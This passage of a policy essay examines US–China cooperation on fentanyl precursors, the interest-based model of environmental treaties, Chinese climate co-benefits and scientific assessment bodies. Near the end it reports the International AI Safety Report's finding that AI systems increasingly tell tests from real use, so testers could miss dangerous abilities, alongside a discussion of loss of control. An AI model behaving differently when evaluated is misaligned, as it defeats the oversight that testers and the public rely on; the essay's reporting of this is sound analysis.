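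In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, including the one on fentanyl. China added three more chemicals to the list in May and two in September, even though it could have treated the bargain as finished. That brought the total to 18, according to the Associated Press (2026). Both additions came close to a Trump–Xi meeting. Reuters' *China sets guidelines for fentanyl-related crimes prior to Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that China also issued new sentencing guidelines the day before the two leaders met in Washington.

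### The joint cases of 2026

Police work has resumed too, although the cases China has publicised do not clearly involve fentanyl. In August a court in Wuhan sentenced a man surnamed Xia to six years in prison and his son to five and a half for organising the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled chemicals, worth 1.69 million yuan (roughly $240,000). The case began with a DEA tip in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

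A case with the FBI moved much faster. The Americans passed on information about two Chinese suspects in early May, and by mid-August Chinese police had arrested 21 people. The case involved chemicals for making synthetic cannabinoids, which dealers had supplied to inmates in American prisons. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) describes the seized chemicals as "non-scheduled". If that is accurate, Chinese police can after all act against sellers of unlisted chemicals when they choose to.

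The two governments also have a forum for exchanging drug intelligence. It dates from 2002 and held its eleventh meeting in February 2026, so it has met less than once every two years on average.

The two leaders promised in Shenzhen in November to cooperate more on drug controls, according to the Chinese account cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the work could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Trump said afterwards that the amount of fentanyl entering the United States by sea had fallen by 97 per cent, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Even if he is right, that figure does not measure the main supply, which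 the cartels bring overland from Mexico.

### Is drug enforcement a bargaining chip?

Felbab-Brown argues that China subordinates drug enforcement to its wider relationship with the United States, helping when it wants better relations and stopping when it has given up on them. She says China has treated Australia the same way. The dates fit her account well. China made its largest concessions in 2018, 2023 and 2025, each time while trying to calm a dispute with Washington, and its interest in cooperating faded in 2020 and 2021 as hopes of better relations faded.

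Beijing replies that American demand caused the crisis and that the tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation. American drug companies and doctors did create much of the addiction by overprescribing painkillers, long before Chinese fentanyl arrived. But demand doesn't explain why Chinese enforcement rises and falls, which is what Felbab-Brown is trying to explain. The complaint about tariffs largely supports her argument, since it accepts that a trade dispute can reduce China's help with drugs.

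Her account needs some adjustment, though. In March 2023 she thought that American sanctions and indictments were unlikely to change China's behaviour, but a year later she credited them with helping to persuade China to resume cooperation. She then predicted that Trump's tariffs would severely weaken that cooperation, which proved too pessimistic. She also wrote in 2023 that Washington tried to keep drug enforcement separate from the wider rivalry, but Trump linked the two when he imposed a tariff over fentanyl.

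Some of the weak enforcement may not be Beijing's decision. Local officials' careers depend on jobs and growth, so they have reason to leave chemical companies alone. There are also thousands of firms involved, most of them small.

### Did Chinese controls reduce American deaths?

In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys and colleagues concluded that there probably was a supply shock and that Chinese action was a possible cause.

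Fentanyl deaths rose 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at about 73,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third, according to a University of Maryland summary by Driscoll (2026).

Several signs suggested that fentanyl had become scarcer. The average purity of the powder the DEA tested fell from around 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Seizures fell by 37 per cent. Reddit posts about fentanyl shortages increased in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed common through 2024, though Vangelov and colleagues acknowledged that people who post there do not represent all drug users.

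They then looked at Canada to narrow down the cause. Canadian criminals make most of that country's fentanyl, so American border enforcement should have little effect on it. Canada also has a different drug policy, with centres where people can take drugs under supervision. Yet deaths fell there at about the same time as in the United States. The producers supplying each country bought their precursors from China, so a Chinese crackdown could explain both declines.

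The main difficulty is timing, because US opioid deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before Biden and Xi announced that cooperation would restart. Humphreys suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before then. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*, Felbab-Brown doubts this because relations were still tense and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any such effort.

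She also warned in 2024 that action against suppliers takes months or years to affect street sales, and that the cartels hold stocks of precursors. If a Chinese crackdown started the fall in deaths, it probably began by early 2023, when China was still refusing to cooperate. No public evidence of such a crackdown has emerged.

The purity figures also have problems. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) compared them with death rates in four US regions. If purity drives deaths, the two should rise and fall together.

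| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity doubled (July 2022–September 2023) | Change while purity fell by more than half (October 2023–September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

In three of the four regions, deaths fell while fentanyl was apparently getting stronger. Vangelov and colleagues reported a modest national correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.63, between deaths and consumer price inflation, which is not thought to cause overdoses. Many things rose during the pandemic and fell after it, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other. In 2023 and 2024, the DEA also concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer, so the 2023 peak in purity may partly reflect which samples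 it tested.

This is a strong objection to the purity evidence, but it mostly doesn't apply to the Reddit posts or the Canadian parallel. In Toronto, at least, deaths had peaked by early 2021, well before purity fell. The regional comparison is also limited because it covers only 27 months and applies one national purity figure to every region.

Other researchers have found evidence for both sides. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* finds that the decline began on the East Coast in the winter of 2022 and moved west. Fentanyl had spread across the country in the same direction, so people in the east had had longer to adapt. The same study links fentanyl's falling share of drug seizures to only 9 per cent of the drop in deaths. On the other side, *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* finds signs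 that drug users in Chicago were taking in less fentanyl.

The fall in overdose deaths has several other possible explanations. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, became much easier to get, and more people received treatment. Doctors now prescribe fewer opioids, so fewer people become addicted. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* treats this trend as a main cause. According to the Cato Institute, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal think the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-term trend and killed many of the people most at risk. A fall in demand would also explain why the street price of fentanyl has not risen, as it normally would in a shortage.

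The evidence best fits a decline in deaths that began for other reasons and that Chinese controls may then have deepened. In the year from October 2023, deaths fell by almost the same proportion in every region for the first time. A national shortage of fentanyl would produce this pattern, but a general recovery from the pandemic might too. The DEA also reports that some Chinese suppliers have become reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad, and that many Mexican producers may be struggling to get key ingredients.

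Jonathan Caulkins, one of Vangelov's co-authors, asks in Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) why traffickers have not found another source. India also sells precursors, and earlier controls on drug ingredients usually worked only briefly. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* reports that methamphetamine became scarcer for some months after governments tightened control of its ingredients in the 2000s, then returned stronger and more plentiful. Traffickers could also switch to nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids made from different chemicals, though China has since controlled them as a class.

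### Can bargaining replace a shared sense of danger?

Bargaining has worked to some extent, and two governments can evidently cooperate on a threat without fearing it equally. China does not fear fentanyl at home, but it has rewritten its drug laws, restricted its exporters and arrested its own citizens.

Some of China's concessions in these bargains have lasted longer than others. The 2019 rule stayed in force throughout the suspension because keeping it took no effort and repealing it would have looked bad. Investigations, arrests and intelligence sharing require continued work, and they faded within about two years of the first bargain. The work that resumed in 2023 has lasted three years so far, but sustaining it has taken new concessions and a series of summits.

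China's enforcement is also hard for Washington to check. When China closed its CFC plants, other countries could look for the gas in the air, but nobody outside China can easily tell whether officials are refusing export licences or prosecuting sellers. Liu finds little public evidence either way. China's embassy says the government shut 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025. But an employee of one chemical manufacturer in Hubei told reporters that the company still sold controlled chemicals to foreign customers, including in Mexico, and that doing so was "not much trouble".

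China has a reason to take small steps because it gets something for each one. It has expanded its export list from 13 chemicals to 16 and then 18, around successive summits. Chemists and regulators may have needed the time between additions, but a government that feared the drug would have less reason to time its controls around summits.

The United States must also be able to keep offering China something. Trump used a tariff as leverage, but the Supreme Court later struck it down, and any president's promise of better relations depends on Congress and the next president. Such a bargain can probably last as long as both leaders value the relationship and have something left to trade.

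### Fentanyl and the four tests

China's behaviour changed after 2019, and direct shipments of fentanyl to the United States almost stopped. The drug's supply changed much less, because production moved to Mexico. There is still no proof that the later controls on precursors saved American lives.

Cooperation on fentanyl was already fading when Biden succeeded Trump in 2021, and the change of president did not revive it. It survived Trump's return in 2025 better than cooperation on health or climate did, because Trump cared about fentanyl and China could use its help to bargain over tariffs.

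Cooperation clearly failed the third test in 2022, when China suspended it. It did better during the 2025 trade war, when China added two precursors to its controls in June despite the tariffs. But that war was partly about fentanyl, so China could expect the controls to help settle it.

On the fourth test, China kept its 2019 rule without getting the tariff relief it wanted, but put less effort into enforcing it. China has continued to add chemicals to its export list since the Supreme Court removed the fentanyl tariff, which is encouraging. But Washington still has something to offer, because China wants a lasting trade deal.

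## Does China join when it gains at home?

China tightened its controls on fentanyl ingredients in the hope of tariff relief, but it built most of its wind and solar farms without any such bargain. A common explanation is that China joins global efforts, and keeps its promises, when doing so benefits it at home, whatever it thinks of the global danger. This mostly fits its climate policy, but it fits fentanyl and epidemics less well. A similar explanation of American behaviour fits only some decisions.

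### A simple model

Suppose a government that is deciding whether to cut pollution compares four sums of money:

- **b**, its own share of the global benefit, meaning the harm that its cut would prevent inside its borders
- **d**, domestic co-benefits, which are gains at home from an action that also serves a global goal, such as cleaner city air from burning less coal
- **s**, side payments from other countries
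- **c**, the cost of the cut, which can include strategic losses such as falling behind a rival in AI

It acts if b + d + s > c.

In the invented example below, a cut costs a country $10 billion a year and prevents $20 billion of damage worldwide, $3 billion of it in that country.

| Invented figures, $ billion a year | Global danger only | Cleaner air added | Payment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share of global benefit (b) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
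| Domestic co-benefit (d) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Side payment (s) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total gain | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Cost (c) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | refuses | refuses | joins |

Other countries gain $17 billion from the cut, so they can easily afford to pay $3 billion for it. If they later stop paying, the country will quit unless its costs have fallen. At a cost of $7 billion, it would continue without the payment.

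The model is only useful if d is limited to gains that someone can estimate separately from the decision, such as better health, lower fuel imports or higher exports. If prestige or a leader's satisfaction also counts as a domestic gain, the model can fit any decision China takes, because such a gain can always be assumed.

### Where the idea comes from

Two political scientists, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, set out to explain why some governments push for strict environmental rules and others resist them. They sort countries by how badly the problem would hurt them and how much it would cost them to cut their pollution:

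| | Low cost of cutting | High cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Badly exposed | pusher | intermediate |
| Little exposed | bystander | dragger |

Pushers should demand strict rules and draggers should resist them, with the other two groups in between. A country can change groups if cheaper technology lowers its costs, a side payment covers part of them, or new evidence persuades it that it is more exposed than it thought. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), a later summary, suggested that China would favour limiting the growth of its emissions if it came to think that rising seas threatened its low-lying coast.

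The scheme largely predicted how countries behaved over ozone, but it predicted only the pushers well over acid rain. Another scholar, Ian Rowlands, applied it to climate policy in 24 countries and found that 11 behaved as predicted. That is not much better than random guessing, which would have got about eight right because he was sorting countries into three groups.

The economist Scott Barrett also asked why a country would stay in a treaty once it had joined. No world government can make it comply, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts for free. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Members can threaten to pollute more if someone leaves, but the threat is hard to believe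 because carrying it out would hurt them too. According to Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, three countries can be too many for some problems, while even 200 can cooperate fully on others.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to change countries' incentives by enforcing both joining and complying. Trade restrictions could do this, though he doubts that strong ones would be credible. He prefers separate agreements for different gases. The Kigali Amendment became such an agreement for HFCs in 2016.

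### The American numbers on ozone

The best-documented example of a government doing this kind of sum is American. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Barrett tabulated. They cover the effects of the Montreal Protocol on the United States alone, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
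| The United States makes the cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties to the treaty make them | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times its costs by acting alone, so it had no reason to cheat. It still wanted a treaty because its benefit would more than double if others joined. Cuts by the United States alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected 50 per cent of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 if nobody acted, 49 per cent if only the United States did, and about 1 per cent under the treaty.

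The benefits come mainly from preventing millions of skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so they depend heavily on how much weight the EPA gave to people not yet born. The EPA may also have wanted the treaty to look good. White House economists reached a similar conclusion, but relied on the EPA's estimates of the lives saved. In a May memo, *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) put the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut at about 100 times the cost. He thought a further 30 per cent cut was also worth making, though by a much smaller margin. His figures assumed that people would not protect themselves, for example by spending less time in the sun.

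Sunstein notes that the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people, so countries like China may have had less to gain. However, a Chinese official had said that a fifth of the people harmed would be Chinese. China joined once there was a fund to pay for the switch.

Some economists concluded that the ozone treaty wrote down what countries would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* disputes this. It projects that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty, based on the link between countries' incomes and their CFC production before the treaty took effect. Both views may be right about different countries. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while China was still building up its industry.

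### Cleaner air and Chinese carbon emissions

In January 2013, smog in Beijing exceeded the top of the scale on the US embassy's air monitor. That September, the Chinese government issued an action plan to cut fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. It issued a second plan in 2018. Both plans aimed mainly to clean the air, although the second also aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

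Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Co-benefits of CO2 emission reduction from China's clean air actions between 2013-2020* that the two plans prevented a net 2.43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 3 per cent of China's emissions over those years. China replaced small coal boilers, closed outdated steel, cement and power plants, moved more than 29 million households off coal heating and scrapped more than 26 million old vehicles. Average fine-particle pollution in 74 major cities fell by more than half. The provinces with the strictest pollution controls generally cut the most carbon.

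The clean-air measures cost about $96 per tonne of carbon dioxide prevented, while renewable energy cost $11 to $12. This suggests that cutting carbon was not the government's main motive, since it could have cut more by spending the money on wind and solar power. These estimates rely partly on unpublished government data about how fully officials carried out each measure, which outsiders cannot check.

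Cleaning the air does not always cut carbon emissions, though. After 2017 the government relied more on filters and similar equipment, which remove pollutants from smoke but use energy and so slightly increase carbon emissions. The air kept improving, but China's carbon emissions had started rising again after 2016. A country that cuts carbon only to clean its air can stop once it finds another way to do so.

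### Do the health gains cover the cost?

Several teams have compared the health gains from Chinese carbon cuts with their cost. *Air quality co-benefits of carbon pricing in China* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) models a carbon price high enough to meet China's promise that its emissions would peak by 2030. By that year, the price would reach $72 a tonne, emissions would be 24 per cent lower than without it, and cleaner air would prevent about 94,000 early deaths a year.

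Whether the health gains cover the policy's cost depends almost entirely on the value placed on a life. Economists usually estimate that value from how much people would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, which tends to rise with income. The health gains were 3.7 times the policy's cost using international values, but only 26 per cent of it using recent Chinese values. The Chinese values are probably the better guide to what Beijing would do, and under them cleaner air alone does not justify the policy.

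Other estimates also vary. A review, *Health Co-Benefits of Environmental Changes in the Context of Carbon Peaking*, cites a finding that by 2030 health gains could offset 18 to 62 per cent of what China's power industry would spend to meet the national climate pledge. *Air quality and health co-benefits of China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking* finds that in 2050 the health gains from keeping warming to 2°C could exceed the costs by between $393 billion and $3 trillion. But *Uncovering the differentiated impacts of carbon neutrality and clean air policies* found that in Beijing and five nearby provinces and cities, where the air is among China's worst, costs would exceed the health gains after 2030.

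All these figures may overstate how much clean air motivates carbon cuts. If filters could prevent the same deaths for $2 billion, a carbon policy that prevents them saves the government only $2 billion, however much those lives are worth. So health gains probably explain only part of China's carbon cuts.

### Industry and energy security

China's growing use of renewable energy avoided more carbon emissions than its clean-air plans did. Shi and colleagues calculate that emissions between 2013 and 2020 would have been 3.78 billion tonnes higher if coal and other thermal plants had generated the extra electricity that renewables supplied. They do not credit this saving to the clean-air plans, because China had been promoting renewable energy since 2005.

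Industrial policy is a likely reason. In 2010, four years before Xi and Obama announced their climate targets, China's cabinet named new energy and electric vehicles among seven "strategic emerging industries". By 2022, according to the International Energy Agency, China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. China earns money from exporting panels whether or not the buyers' governments care about the climate.

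Energy security is another reason. China imports most of its oil but mines most of its own coal, so a government worried about foreign suppliers would promote electric cars and keep burning coal, as China has done. If it were worried mainly about the climate, it would promote electric cars but give up coal. Instead, after electricity shortages in 2021, China told its mines to produce more coal, and it went on to approve many new coal plants.

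These motives help explain why one of Sunstein's predictions failed. He wrote in 2007 that China and India were "most unlikely to participate" in a climate agreement if the United States did not. China has since strengthened its targets twice while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. Solar panels and batteries had become much cheaper by then, and China was the main seller. This fits Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's earlier argument that new technology could turn reluctant countries into willing ones.

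### Other explanations

China may also act to improve its reputation. This could explain why Xi promised carbon neutrality at the United Nations in 2020, when the United States was about to leave the Paris Agreement and China could look responsible by comparison. It does not explain well why China replaced hundreds of thousands of boilers, since few foreigners would notice. China's cautious targets also suggest that it does not want to sacrifice much for a better reputation.

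Foreign pressure can change some countries' policies. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews, summarised by Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, suggest that pressure from within the European Union shaped British climate policy. American pressure probably affected what China announced in 2014 more than what it built. The US embassy's air monitor, which led China's own citizens to put pressure on their government, may have had more influence. The embassy posted its readings online over Chinese objections, and Beijing residents could compare them with the milder official figures.

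Learning from scientists is partly a rival explanation and partly included in the model, since governments can only weigh harms they know about. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after learning how badly its own forests were damaged. Chinese scientists also argue for climate policy on domestic grounds. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Neutrality* page recommends tackling air pollution and climate change together "to align the national interest with the global need".

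Leaders' priorities are the hardest explanation to rule out. Kawashima's interviewees thought individual politicians had been decisive in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, whatever the costs. Xi took over the Communist Party in November 2012, two months before Beijing's worst smog, so the timing of the first clean-air plan fits a new leader's priorities as well as a public health crisis. No public record shows how Chinese leaders weighed the two.

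### What the model gets wrong

China can cooperate without a gain at home, as it did on fentanyl. Controlling the drug brings it little domestic benefit, but it acted when Washington offered something in return. The full model allows for this through side payments, but the simpler claim that China acts when it benefits domestically does not.

A gain at home is not always enough for China to cooperate. China would have gained much from early warning about SARS and COVID-19, since most of the first victims were Chinese, but officials hid both outbreaks at first because they expected to be blamed. The foam makers who went back to CFC-11 saved money while the country risked its reputation and its payments. In each case the people who made the decision had different interests from the country as a whole, which a model that treats China as a single actor cannot capture.

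Democracies have the same problem. Benedick (2005), who led the American ozone negotiators, told the US Senate that his team had come across official European Community instructions drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. He also argues that governments accepted real short-term costs to prevent a danger that was still speculative, rather than simply adding up gains.

### Does the United States behave the same way?

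The model explains the two best-known American decisions. The United States led on ozone, where its own estimates showed enormous gains, and refused to join the Kyoto Protocol, where influential studies suggested it would lose money even if every party complied. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that for the world as a whole, Kyoto's benefits should still exceed its costs if countries cut emissions as cheaply as possible.

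But the United States has also turned down good bargains. George H. W. Bush's administration at first opposed paying about $25 million into the ozone fund, although the EPA's figures imply that the country stood to gain about $2.2 trillion from other countries' cuts. It probably feared that the fund would lead to a much more expensive one for climate change.

The Clean Power Plan is a clearer failure for the model. *An Analysis of Costs and Health Co-Benefits for a U.S. Power Plant Carbon Standard* found that under a standard very similar to the plan, the health gains would exceed the costs by $17 billion a year in 2020, even without counting any benefit to the climate. The plan never took effect. Its costs would have fallen heavily on coal companies and states that relied on coal, and they fought it in court. Millions of people would have shared the benefits, but most of them did not know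 they stood to gain. The law on HFCs did much better in Congress because the American companies that made the substitutes wanted it.

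## Do shared scientific assessments bring the two governments to act?

Standing panels of scientists have advised the US and Chinese governments on ozone loss and climate change for more than three decades. The ozone panels led most directly to action, because governments asked them practical questions and could act on the answers through an existing treaty. The climate panel gave both governments the same findings, but they acted differently, and the United States left the panel in January 2026. Two newer bodies now report on AI, but neither has the backing of both governments.

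### How experts might change what a government wants

The best-known theory on this subject comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) argued that governments facing a complicated problem often do not know what their interests are, so they turn to specialists, whose description of the problem shapes what they want. He called such specialists an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a set of policies they want adopted. According to Haas, these experts explain what causes the problem, help governments identify their interests, propose policies and identify the points worth negotiating. If experts in rival countries trust the same methods, their governments may come to want compatible things.

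In the previous section's model, governments knew what their countries would gain. In the invented example, a country refused to spend $10 billion because it would gain only $3 billion from a pollution cut and $5 billion from cleaner air. If scientists convinced its government that the gain from the pollution cut was $6 billion, the total gain would be $11 billion, and the country would join without being paid.

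The main objection is that governments choose which experts to hear. A government that dislikes a finding can appoint other advisers or stop sending delegates. It can also withhold evidence, as China did when WHO experts asked for data on the origin of COVID-19. So the experts who seem influential may be the ones whose advice already suited their government.

Even scholars who think experts matter accept part of this objection. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that American experts played a key role in creating the shared ideas behind nuclear arms control, but that they belonged to several factions and political conditions determined which of their ideas survived. The evidence for the theory is also narrow. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research has looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. A study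 of one success cannot show how often governments ignored equally good advice.

If Haas is right, we would expect a government to change its policy after an assessment, towards something the government did not want before. If the objection is right, we would expect the change to come before the assessment, or when a new leader takes office.

### Engineers and line-by-line approval

The ozone treaty has separate panels on the science, the environmental effects, and technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that used the banned chemicals. It tells governments for which uses industry can replace a chemical, by when, and at what cost.

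Suppose the panel finds that refrigerator makers can switch within three years, but makers of asthma inhalers need ten. Governments can then set an early deadline and exempt inhalers. They did exempt inhalers, which kept using CFCs for years. Industry engineers have a conflict of interest, since a company that sells a substitute gains from an early ban and its competitor may gain from a late one. But the engineers also know things about their factories that few outsiders do.

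The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, answers much broader questions. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. It does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review the published evidence, in three main reports on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes what happens to each draft:

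1. Experts review it.
2. Experts and governments review it together.
3. Governments review it again.
4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments soften findings they dislike. But once governments have approved the findings, they all recognise them as a factual basis for negotiation, according to news.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*. The IPCC does not tell governments what to do, and no treaty turns its findings into binding deadlines.

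### China inside the panels

Chinese scientists have held senior posts on both sets of panels. Tang Xiaoyan, an atmospheric chemist at Peking University, co-chaired the ozone treaty's panel on environmental effects in the 1990s. Zhang Xiaoye co-chairs the group writing the IPCC's next report on the physical science of climate change. The head of China's weather service said in 2025 that more than 100 Chinese authors had contributed to the IPCC's work.

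China's government delegates take part in approving the text of IPCC summaries. In March 2023 they tried to cut a central finding from one, that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C. They were willing to leave the same numbers in a chart, according to Quartz, which suggests that they objected more to the finding's prominence than to the science.

The longest dispute is over when the next three IPCC reports will appear. In the six earlier rounds, governments took between seven months and just under two years to agree a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*. The current round began in July 2023, and more than three years later they still have not agreed one.

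The scientists in charge proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028. That November, governments are due to review their progress towards the Paris Agreement's goals in the global stocktake. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want more time, and opponents of the scientists' plan would push the second and third reports into 2029, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

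Those who want more time have a reasonable case. IPCC authors are unpaid, and scientists in poorer countries have fewer resources for publishing research before the cut-off date. Their governments also have fewer people to review thousands of pages. Those who oppose a delay suspect that countries which produce a lot of oil, gas or coal want to escape pressure in 2028. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

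China's motives are hard to determine. At a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, its delegates joined those of Saudi Arabia and Russia in playing down the reports' value to the stocktake, an argument unrelated to scientists' workloads, according to Carbon Brief's *'Frustrating and disappointing' meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* (2026). Yet when China hosted a meeting in Hangzhou in 2025, it supported adding plain-language overviews to the reports, while Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed the addition.

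It is unclear whether China still wants 2029. In October 2026, AFP named China among the countries pushing for that date, in ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). But Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* omits China from its list of governments that backed 2029 at that month's meeting in Addis Ababa. AFP also reported that China might bid to host the 2028 climate summit.

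In early December, governments agreed on the IPCC's 2027 budget but again put off talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). They next meet in Singapore in March.

Governments' nearly three-year dispute over the date of a report suggests that the reports have influence. But some governments seem to worry that the reports will give other countries arguments to use against them. That kind of influence is not enough for Haas's theory, which requires a government to change its own mind.

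### Did taking part change Chinese policy?

The best place to look for such a change is in what Chinese scientists told their own government. China published the first of its four national climate assessments at the end of 2006 and adopted its first national climate programme six months later. This sequence fits Haas's theory, but China was already promoting renewable energy by then, for reasons such as energy security.

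International science may have influenced the form of China's later promises. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to hold warming to 1.5°C, or around 2070 to hold it to 2°C. Two years later, Xi promised that China would be carbon neutral before 2060, which falls between the two dates. He probably would not have chosen this kind of goal if scientists had not made it the usual way to measure climate policy.

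The science has had less visible effect on how much China promises to do soon. China's target for 2035 is to cut emissions to 7–10 per cent below their peak, whereas the finding its delegates tried to remove was that global emissions should fall by two-thirds by then. That figure does not determine China's share, but the gap is very large.

China's ozone policy also only weakly supports the theory that shared scientific assessments lead governments to act. In the 1980s Beijing accepted that ozone loss was dangerous, but it waited for the Montreal Protocol's fund before acting. It did raid hidden factories after foreign scientists published their measurements of CFC-11, but it did so because the measurements showed China was failing to keep an existing commitment, and they did not lead it to adopt a new goal.

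Taking part in the assessments seems to have given China's climate policy some of its numbers and vocabulary, while domestic interests decided most of the rest. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, expects the next reports to have a similarly limited effect. He told Carbon Brief that publishing them sooner would increase the pressure on governments but would not change the "fundamental calculations of interest" behind climate politics.

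### The United States leaves the IPCC

The United States was the IPCC's biggest funder, providing around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions after 1988, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, according to *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025).

Just before the IPCC met in Hangzhou in February 2025, Axios reported that the Trump administration had denied American officials permission to attend. NASA also ended the contract for the staff who supported the IPCC's group on limiting emissions. NASA's chief scientist, who co-chaired that group, did not attend either. The United States had never missed an IPCC meeting before, and it left the organisation eleven months later.

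The meeting in Hangzhou went ahead without the Americans. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Keating and colleagues that nobody had mentioned their absence, and that about 60 member countries miss any given meeting. Money is a bigger worry, because by March 2026 the IPCC had been spending more than it received for several years, although Sweden had promised to raise its contribution by 150 per cent. Skea pointed out that other countries had also made up the shortfall after Trump's first administration cut American funding in 2017.

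The US record is the strongest evidence for the objection to Haas. American delegates helped approve six rounds of assessments between 1990 and 2023, yet American policy reversed in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each time because a new president took office rather than because of new findings. The assessments did matter to governments already willing to act. Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports get credit for informing the temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, which Obama's negotiators helped write.

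### The two scientific bodies on AI

The International AI Safety Report began with the 2023 summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. The British government commissioned it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Two scientists from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, were senior advisers to the first full edition in January 2025, alongside many researchers from American universities.

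More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), the report's second edition. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists China among the countries on the advisory panel, but not the United States. The US government had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

Bengio and his colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control. But the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. They could also tell a test from real use more often, which could cause testers to miss a dangerous ability. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

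In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, by 117 votes to 2, for terms that run until February 2029, according to the United Nations. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Secretary-General's list of members included two people each from China and the United States (IISD lists the countries), so American experts can sit on a panel that their government opposes. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", Newsday reported. She was rejecting the UN's authority over AI, and the panel had not yet published any findings for her to dispute.

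The panel has to report every year. Its first report informed a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to a Brookings briefing (2026).

| Body | Who does the work | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | engineers and other experts, many from industry | can set binding deadlines on its advice |
| IPCC | volunteer scientists | approve summaries line by line |
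| International AI Safety Report | independent experts under one chair | nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| UN panel on AI | 40 experts | appointed the members and discuss the reports |

Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, so they cannot delay it for years or delete a finding. But they have not accepted its findings either. Its advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so China's place on the panel does not commit Beijing to anything.

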